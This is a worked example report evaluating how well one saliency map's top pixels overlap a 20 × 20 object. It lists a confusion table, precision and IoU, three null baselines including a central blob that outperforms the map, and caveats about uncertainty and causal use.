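The report below covers the example map, where the object is a 20 × 20 square in the middle of the frame. The map has a ratio of 12.5 and a z-score of 48, but a central blob is nearly twice as precise as the map. The report lists three nulls so that readers can see this. A full benchmark would use the same rows, with a column for each group of target sizes and an interval for every average.

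| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The map's highest-scoring pixels overlap the object more than random placement would |
| Target | Pixel outline covering 400 of 10,000 pixels (*t* = 0.04) |
| Threshold | The 400 highest pixels (*q* = 0.04), to match the size of the outline |
| Confusion table | 200 TP, 200 FP, 200 FN, 9,400 TN |
| Raw scores | Precision 0.50, IoU 0.33 |
| Attainable range | 0 to 1 for both scores |
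| Null 1: scattered pixels | Precision 0.04, which gives the map a skill score of 0.48 |
| Null 2: random 20 × 20 patches | Precision 0.06, which gives the map a skill score of 0.47; the map beats 96% of patches |
| Null 3: central blob of 400 pixels | Precision 0.91, which is 0.41 above the map |
| Threshold-free scores | ROC AUC 0.90 (chance 0.50), AUPRC 0.45 (chance 0.04) |
| Uncertainty | No interval, because there is only one image |
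| Number of comparisons | One map at one threshold |
| Does the model use the object? | Unknown without an experiment on the model |
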